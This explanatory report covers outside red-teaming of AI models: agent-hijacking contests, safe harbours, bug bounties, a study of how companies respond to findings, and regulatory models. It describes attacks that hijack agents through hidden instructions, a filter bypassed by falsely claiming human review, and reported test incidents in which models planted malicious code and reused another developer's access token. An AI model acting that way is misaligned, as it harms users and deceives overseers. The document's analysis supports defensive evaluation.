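The best-known figure from the first contest is a success rate of 12.7 per cent, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) calculates per session instead of per attempt. If someone fails four times in one session and succeeds on the fifth try, the rate is 20 per cent by attempt and 100 per cent by session. Rates from two contests are therefore comparable only if both are calculated the same way. The models, tasks and rules also changed, so the similar rates in the table don't mean that agents stayed equally vulnerable.

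Every model in the first contest failed on every type of behaviour that entrants targeted. In the second, the attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5 per cent is a problem for an agent that reads thousands of messages. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A contest's success rate depends heavily on who enters. Suppose 90 beginners make 100 attempts each and succeed 1 per cent of the time, while 10 experts make 1,000 attempts each and succeed 10 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 5.7 per cent. If the experts don't enter, it falls to 1 per cent, though the model is as safe as before. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled entrants disproportionately influenced their results.

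Prizes also affect the rate. The first contest paid partly for the total number of successes, which rewards entrants for reusing an attack that works. In the second, the organisers removed exact duplicates but kept near copies. OpenAI's o3 joined the first contest late, which may have inflated its rate because entrants had already practised for weeks. The organisers of the second contest reduced some of these effects by hiding the models' names and starting entrants on a randomly chosen model. Most models then faced a similar number of people, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates.

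Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because entrants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much, but they may have more time, more money and a chance to adapt as the agent responds. A criminal with a valuable attack also has little reason to reveal it for a share of $40,000. Successes in the second contest kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so entrants had not run out of ways to break the models when it ended. The contests are good evidence that determined people can make these agents fail, but they can't establish how often real users will be affected.

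Entrants needed no contract with a developer, but developers sponsored both contests, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper on the second one. Gray Swan has since made that contest a recurring event, with six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, the developer of Beam, and other companies are also sponsoring a public bounty for attacks on agents in the form that customers use.

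### Terms of service and the law

A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave outside a contest may be breaking its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven developers in 2024 and found that leading companies' terms prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws, such as ways around a model's safeguards. Companies could close an account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

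"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during good-faith research, but it omits most details to protect the researchers. It describes one case, in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees.

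The researchers acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from informal conversations with colleagues. It leaves out people whom the rules deterred entirely, so it may understate this effect. But they also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

Lawsuits are a further risk in the United States. Federal laws let companies sue people who use a computer without authorisation or get around technical protections on copyrighted material. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue them. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that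 the department's policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour with two parts. In the legal part, a company would promise not to sue researchers who test only permitted systems, respect other people's data, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith. In the technical part, the company would promise not to penalise researchers' accounts.

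A biologist who tests a public model's answers about pathogens would need the company to promise both not to sue and not to suspend the account over the research. With only the legal promise, an automated system might still close the account on the first day. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, or that an independent body could hear appeals after a suspension. Neither promise would protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters for tests that might produce illegal images.

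In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, with a standard report form, company programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing a report to everyone it affects. Results from the second Gray Swan contest support the case for a shared system. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, so a flaw found in one company's model often affects its competitors' models too.

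### What developers have adopted

OpenAI extended its legal protection to some academic safety research after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal. Cohere allowed stress tests of its models, though without an explicit legal promise. But in February 2025, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, still found no major developer with comprehensive protections. It argued that if companies did not adopt a safe harbour, governments should require one, as the EU already does for some social media research. The Federation of American Scientists has urged Congress to create one for generative AI.

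Companies have moved faster on bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. Much of the money is for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The second offer lasted about a week, but Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is now permanent. Anyone can also report a universal jailbreak for biological threats through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*. In 2026 OpenAI made its own biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000, though the programme is private.

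OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and attacks that hijack an agent, among other things, but not jailbreaks. A hijacking attack must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule excludes flukes, but also an attack that works one time in ten, which could still hijack about 100 agents if someone sent it to 1,000.

A bounty covers less than a safe harbour because the company decides which flaws are worth reporting. Someone who finds that a model gives worse medical advice in Hindi than in English has found a real flaw, but few bounty programmes would pay for it or clearly protect the research.

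HackerOne tried to fill this gap in January 2026 with its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if others sue them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported some of these terms. The safe harbor applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. A business that builds a product on another developer's model may therefore be unable to authorise research on that model.

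Until May 2026, Anthropic's policy for reporting security flaws excluded red-teaming of its models and directed jailbreak reports to a separate address. Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith (Anthropic, 2026), the clause Longpre and colleagues had most wanted companies to drop. Researchers had to wait for Anthropic's written notice before publishing a flaw, although the company said it wanted only to coordinate the timing. It has since replaced this programme with a public bounty.

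Account bans remain a concern outside research too. In late 2026 Google suspended a developer's whole Google account in a dispute over Antigravity, its coding tool. After protests, Google changed the terms so that users who break Antigravity's rules can lose access only to that tool (Sharma, 2026, *Google makes an important promise after account ban controversy*). The case did not involve safety research, but a researcher is more likely to test the tool if the risk is losing access to one product rather than years of email.

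### Misuse, poor reports and unreleased models

The most serious objection to a safe harbour is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, and that a court could examine their conduct afterwards. Someone who found a dangerous flaw and used or sold it would have no protection.

This is a good answer for the legal promise, which doesn't require a company to switch off any filter, but a weaker one for the technical promise. If a company stops blocking an account that asks about pathogens, a court case months later won't undo any harm. Advance vetting makes sense for research that dangerous, while a fair appeals process is probably enough for someone who studies bias or bad medical advice.

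Companies also worry about duplicate and worthless reports. The second Gray Swan contest gives some idea of the burden. Entrants had seen how the agent responded before they asked the judges to score 67,634 attacks, yet only 13 per cent passed. Automated judges could handle that volume, but a company's staff could not easily check thousands of vague complaints. AI tools make such complaints easier to write, and under its old policy Anthropic could close false or theoretical reports written by AI.

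Asking for a working demonstration filters out many bad reports, and a standard form would make duplicates easier to spot. Duplicates can also show which flaws the company should fix sooner, because if ten people independently find the same flaw within a week, attackers can probably find it too.

The objection that these outsiders can't examine internal models has no complete answer. They can't find out whether an unreleased agent has tampered with its monitors, and they usually start work after the public is already exposed to a model's flaws. Developers could allow some of this scrutiny earlier. The first Gray Swan contest let the public attack several models before their release, though the developers decided which models to enter.

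## Whether findings change what companies and governments do

Outsiders have published hundreds of reports on frontier models, but their findings protect people only if someone fixes the flaw, restricts the model or holds back a release. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler at Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, counts how often companies and governments visibly acted. Companies had not publicly disclosed a specific and proportionate response to 154 of 179 findings of significant risk (86 per cent).

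### How the study counted

The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed the findings in several steps.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible hazard | 211 |
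| Met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance | 179 |
| Had a specific, proportionate and public response from the company | 25 |

Suppose an institute reports that a named model gave a novice usable steps for growing a pathogen. This would be among the 211 because the result is adverse and developers' own safety frameworks treat help with biological weapons as a hazard. The company would get credit for a response only if it announced a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. A blog post that thanked the institute and promised to keep improving would be too vague. A new filter that blocked the questions would not count either if the company never said why it had added it.

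The study took its hazards from developers' own frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to object that it used someone else's idea of danger. The coders still had to judge what was credible and proportionate. The lead author, Casper, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for much stricter outside checks, and so had a view on the subject before the counting began.

Governments visibly took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19 per cent), and only one of those cases involved binding action. The Information reported that the White House has withheld key documents about its testing framework, so some official use of findings may be secret. Evaluators can't learn from secret use whether anyone has read their reports.

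### What the 86 per cent can't show

Companies may have silently fixed some of the 154 findings, so the figure doesn't mean that they ignored 86 per cent of serious findings. If they silently fixed a third of the 154, they acted on 76 of the 179, or 42 per cent. If they silently fixed half, the share is 57 per cent. A company may have a good reason to keep quiet, such as not wanting to describe a weakness that still exists in a competitor's model. It may also have found the flaw itself before the outsiders did.

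The study could make companies look less responsive than they are, because it starts from published evaluation reports. Testers often tell the company privately, and a flaw that the company fixes the next day may never appear in a report. Suppose evaluators find 100 flaws. Companies quickly fix 60 that were reported privately, and the evaluators publish the other 40, of which 6 get a public response. A study of the published findings would show no response to 85 per cent of them, although companies had dealt with 66 of the 100 flaws.

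Each finding also counts equally, however serious it is. A developer that fixed one flaw that could help kill thousands of people, but left nine that might help a petty fraudster, would have failed to respond to 90 per cent of the findings. If it fixed the nine and left the one, the figure would be only 10 per cent. The figure also depends on timing, because a company had less than four months to respond to an August report before the study appeared.

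Some of the 25 public responses may not have fixed the flaws they addressed. A company can announce a specific safeguard that doesn't work, and the study's definition of a response doesn't require anyone to have tested the safeguard.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, has a similar limitation. It relies on public documents and acknowledges that it probably underestimates what companies do. It suggests using surveys and interviews to uncover private practices, and incident reports or enforcement actions as independent evidence. A more direct way to check the Belfer findings would be to ask the original evaluators to rerun their tests on models still in use. This would show whether the flaw remained, but not who had prompted any fix.

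The study concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify, a narrower claim than its headline figure might suggest. That conclusion seems right, and it matters even if developers fixed many problems without announcing it, because a hospital choosing a model can't tell an unannounced fix from no fix.

No developer or assessor appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December. OpenAI's May playbook, which predates the study, describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. By that standard, an evaluation can be useful without changing anything, for example by confirming that a safeguard works. That is a fair point about evaluations in general, but it doesn't explain what happened after 179 findings of significant risk.

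### Flaws that companies did fix

The best-documented fixes followed tests by the British and American government institutes in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI, since renamed CAISSI, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent through hidden instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

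The British institute spent longer on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 it attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The two met roughly every week. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product or how it enforced its policies, and others led it to train the filters further. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

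Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar changes to the filters meant to detect attempts to get around its models' safeguards. Government testers found they could get past an early version by falsely stating that a human had reviewed the exchange, and Anthropic patched the flaw. Another attack disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one technique.

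Individual specialists also tested ChatGPT Agent for OpenAI. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* reports that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks, that 16 of these attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and that engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch.

Only some of the fixes that followed government tests came before release. CAISI found its two flaws in ChatGPT Agent after launch, and Anthropic's account covers flaws from both before and after deployment. Brundage and colleagues nonetheless cite the tests as evidence that outsiders find problems that developers then fix before release.

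The evidence that these tests caused the fixes is quite strong, because testers reported particular flaws and the companies then changed the parts of their systems that contained them, in one case within a day. The companies might have found the flaws without help, since both were running large testing programmes. CAISI's attack is the most persuasive evidence that they needed help, because recognising that two apparently harmless flaws were dangerous together required an unusual mix of skills.

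It is much harder to establish how much safer the fixes made the products. OpenAI reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger, and that by the end a successful attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. UK AISI publicly welcomed both companies' accounts. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, and neither published success rates for the same set of attacks before and after the fixes. In *ChatGPT Agent*, ailabwatch pointed out that after OpenAI fixed the flaws that testers had found, nobody knew how hard it was to find new ones.

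Two teams testing a model independently could give a rough estimate of how many flaws it has. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and only 2 are on both lists. The second team has found 2 of the first team's 12, or a sixth. If it found a sixth of all the flaws, there are about 60, and the two teams together have found only 20. If both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, the estimate of 60 is too low. Publishing the overlap between testers' reports would give readers a better idea of what remained than publishing a list of everything the company had fixed.

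All of these repairs were to safeguards. They cost the companies little and protected their customers, and neither company's account mentions delaying a product. The cases are therefore weak evidence about how a developer would respond to a finding that threatened a launch.

Some more recent company reactions were public and attributed but were not fixes. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos 5's behaviour after the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during the institute's July tests. OpenAI published an account of how GPT-5.6 Sol, also in the institute's tests, had reused another developer's exposed access token without permission. Neither document would count as a response on its own under the Belfer definition, because an analysis can lead to a mitigation but isn't one. The institute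 itself announced changes, including better isolation and monitoring of its tests.

Companies can also stop cooperating. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the British institute, which it had never bypassed before. The institute's tests had led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards a year earlier, but the institute had no power to insist on testing the new model.

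### Why findings bind in other industries

The Belfer team compared AI evaluators with bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. American regulators provide working examples of such rules.

| Industry | What the company must do after a finding | Who checks the repair | Last resort |
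|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Answer a warning letter, normally within 15 working days | Inspectors, who can return to the factory | Order a recall or close the factory |
| Drugs | Propose a new safety label within 30 days of an official notice, or argue against it | Officials who review the proposal | Order the change or withdraw approval |
| Aviation | Repair the aircraft by the date in a safety directive | Inspectors, using maintenance records | Ground the aircraft |
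| Nuclear power | Explain a violation and its correction by a set date | Inspectors, including some based at the plant | Order a shutdown |
| Banking | Agree a plan with dates for correcting the problem | Examiners | Fine the bank or order it to stop |

The regulator doesn't often need its last resort, because a food company that ignores a warning letter knows what may follow. It does most of its work through letters and return visits. Nuclear regulators also grade each finding by its importance for safety, and the more serious findings bring extra inspections. The Belfer figures give every AI finding equal weight, and a similar grading system would help with that problem.

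A deadline for replying can be useful even when the investigator cannot order changes. America's National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can only recommend changes. By law, the Department of Transportation must answer each recommendation to it in writing within 90 days, and give reasons if it refuses to carry one out. If AI developers had a similar duty, their replies to the 154 findings would show whether they had fixed each flaw, had decided to leave it, or were still working on it.

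Many of these powers came only after people had died. In 1937 a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The Food and Drug Administration tracked down the remaining bottles, but it could seize them only because the maker had called the product an "elixir", which legally implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to seize the drug, even knowing it was lethal. The following year, Congress required makers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

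Drug law puts the burden of proof on the maker. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* objects, accurately, that AI evaluation reverses this by letting companies continue until an outsider demonstrates that a system is dangerous. Moving the burden to developers would be harder than the comparison suggests, because drug trials have an accepted design and nobody yet has a test that shows a frontier model is safe. The British institute warns that its own evaluations are not comprehensive assessments of safety. Until better tests exist, a strict rule would either block every release or let companies pass on weak evidence.

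Formal powers also fail when the regulator depends on the company for information. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in 2019. Brundage and colleagues conclude from this that self-certification creates dangerous conflicts of interest, and that auditors need to do technical work instead of relying on a company's assurances.

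A developer can withdraw a frontier model that runs on its own servers more easily than a company can withdraw aircraft or food, because it can switch the model off within minutes. But nobody can recall the weights of an open model once people have copied them, so a finding about an open model needs to arrive before release to have its full effect.

### Answering a finding and testing the repair

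Two recent proposals would apply ordinary inspection steps to AI. One, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), suggests that after an assessment the developer could publish which recommendations it will adopt, who is responsible and by when, then report on progress. This would directly address the Belfer team's complaint and would take little effort. But it works only if the assessment itself becomes public, and the paper warns that an exit clause would let a company suppress a bad report.

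*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a retest after a company acts on an evaluation's findings. The company would report its corrective actions, and its reasons for them, to the verification organisation and to the body that oversees that organisation. The verification organisation would then check that the corrections worked in actual use and had not caused related problems. Both bodies would see the full record, including confidential material. Businesses that build products on the model would receive only the findings relevant to their own systems.

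The less often an attack worked, the more attempts a retest needs. CAISI's attack worked about half the time, so if the company had changed nothing, ten attempts in a row would all fail well under 1 per cent of the time. An attack that worked 5 per cent of the time would fail ten times in a row 60 per cent of the time if the company had changed nothing, and the tester would need 59 failures in a row to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The tester should also try variations on the attack, because a company can block the exact wording in a report and leave the weakness in place.

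### Accreditation

To guard against incompetent auditors, Brundage and colleagues propose certifying them at different levels, with endorsements for specialities such as biology or security. At present a developer can hire almost anyone and call the result an independent audit, and customers cannot easily tell a careful assessor from a careless one.

Accreditation would do less about the 154 findings. Companies might find it harder to dismiss a certified assessor's report as amateur work, but they could also use the lack of a certificate as a reason to ignore everyone else. Many useful findings come from academics and hobbyists who would never apply for a certificate, so a duty to respond should cover any finding that comes with a working demonstration.

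If every auditor had to use the same approved tests, they would all have the same blind spots. A practical exam in which auditors look for planted flaws would leave them free to choose their methods.

### A body that audits the auditors

A competent auditor can still be lenient towards a client. American financial auditing had this problem before the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, and Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year, rechecks some of their audits, and can fine a firm or bar it from the work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

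Such a body could help with the redactions that weaken many published assessments. For example, its inspectors could read the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report on research acceleration and state publicly whether it supported METR's conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the inspectors, but the inspectors would not need Anthropic's goodwill for their next project.

When the accounting board criticises a firm's quality controls, it keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. An AI body could apply the same rule to developers, with a much shorter period. Developers could then fix a weakness without revealing it to attackers, but the body would publish any weakness they left unfixed.

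The threat to revoke accreditation is believable only if other auditors can take over the work. After Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002, only four large accounting firms remained, and regulators have had reason to fear losing another. AI has far fewer organisations that can test for loss of control, so an oversight body might hesitate to suspend any of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that, until a government creates such a body, companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of how good the audits are. These studies could start now, but the researchers would have no right to see confidential evidence.

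In September 2026, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers, as its model. The authority can fine and expel brokers, but its power comes from the law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it and places it under a federal agency's supervision. An AI standards body without that legal backing would have the same problem as the British institute had with Mythos 5.1, because a developer could decide not to submit its next model.

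### Conditions on government contracts

Governments buy a lot of software, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits of the frontier models they buy, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence. This would give companies a financial reason to act on findings. A contract could set a deadline for answering a report, allow a retest and let the agency stop paying if the flaw remains. Such requirements would not always need a new law.

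The clause's force depends on how the value of the contract compares with the cost of complying. A developer would probably make a $5 million repair to keep a $200 million contract, but it would be less likely to hold back a model for three months if the delay cost it $1 billion in other sales. The agency may also be unwilling to enforce the clause once its staff rely on the product, particularly if other suppliers' products have similar flaws.

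A purchasing condition usually covers the product that the agency buys, so it would not apply to models that a developer uses only internally unless the contract required an audit of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend company-wide audits for other reasons, and a large buyer such as a defence ministry might have enough influence to insist on one.

### Conditions on insurance

An insurer can require an audit before it offers cover and raise the premium if the developer leaves a serious finding unanswered. This only works where insurance for the harm exists, and some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies altogether. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask governments to decide quickly which exclusions they will allow, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

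Insurance would suit flaws like the ones CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which could let an attacker impersonate users on other websites. The losses would be moderate, fairly easy to price and likely to produce claims, so an insurer would want proof of the repair. It would have much less reason to insist on a fix for a catastrophic risk, because its losses are capped. A developer could also decline to fix a flaw if the repair cost more than the higher premium. If a repair would cost $2 million and leaving the flaw would add $500,000 a year to the premium, a company that planned to replace the model within a year would save money by paying the higher premium.
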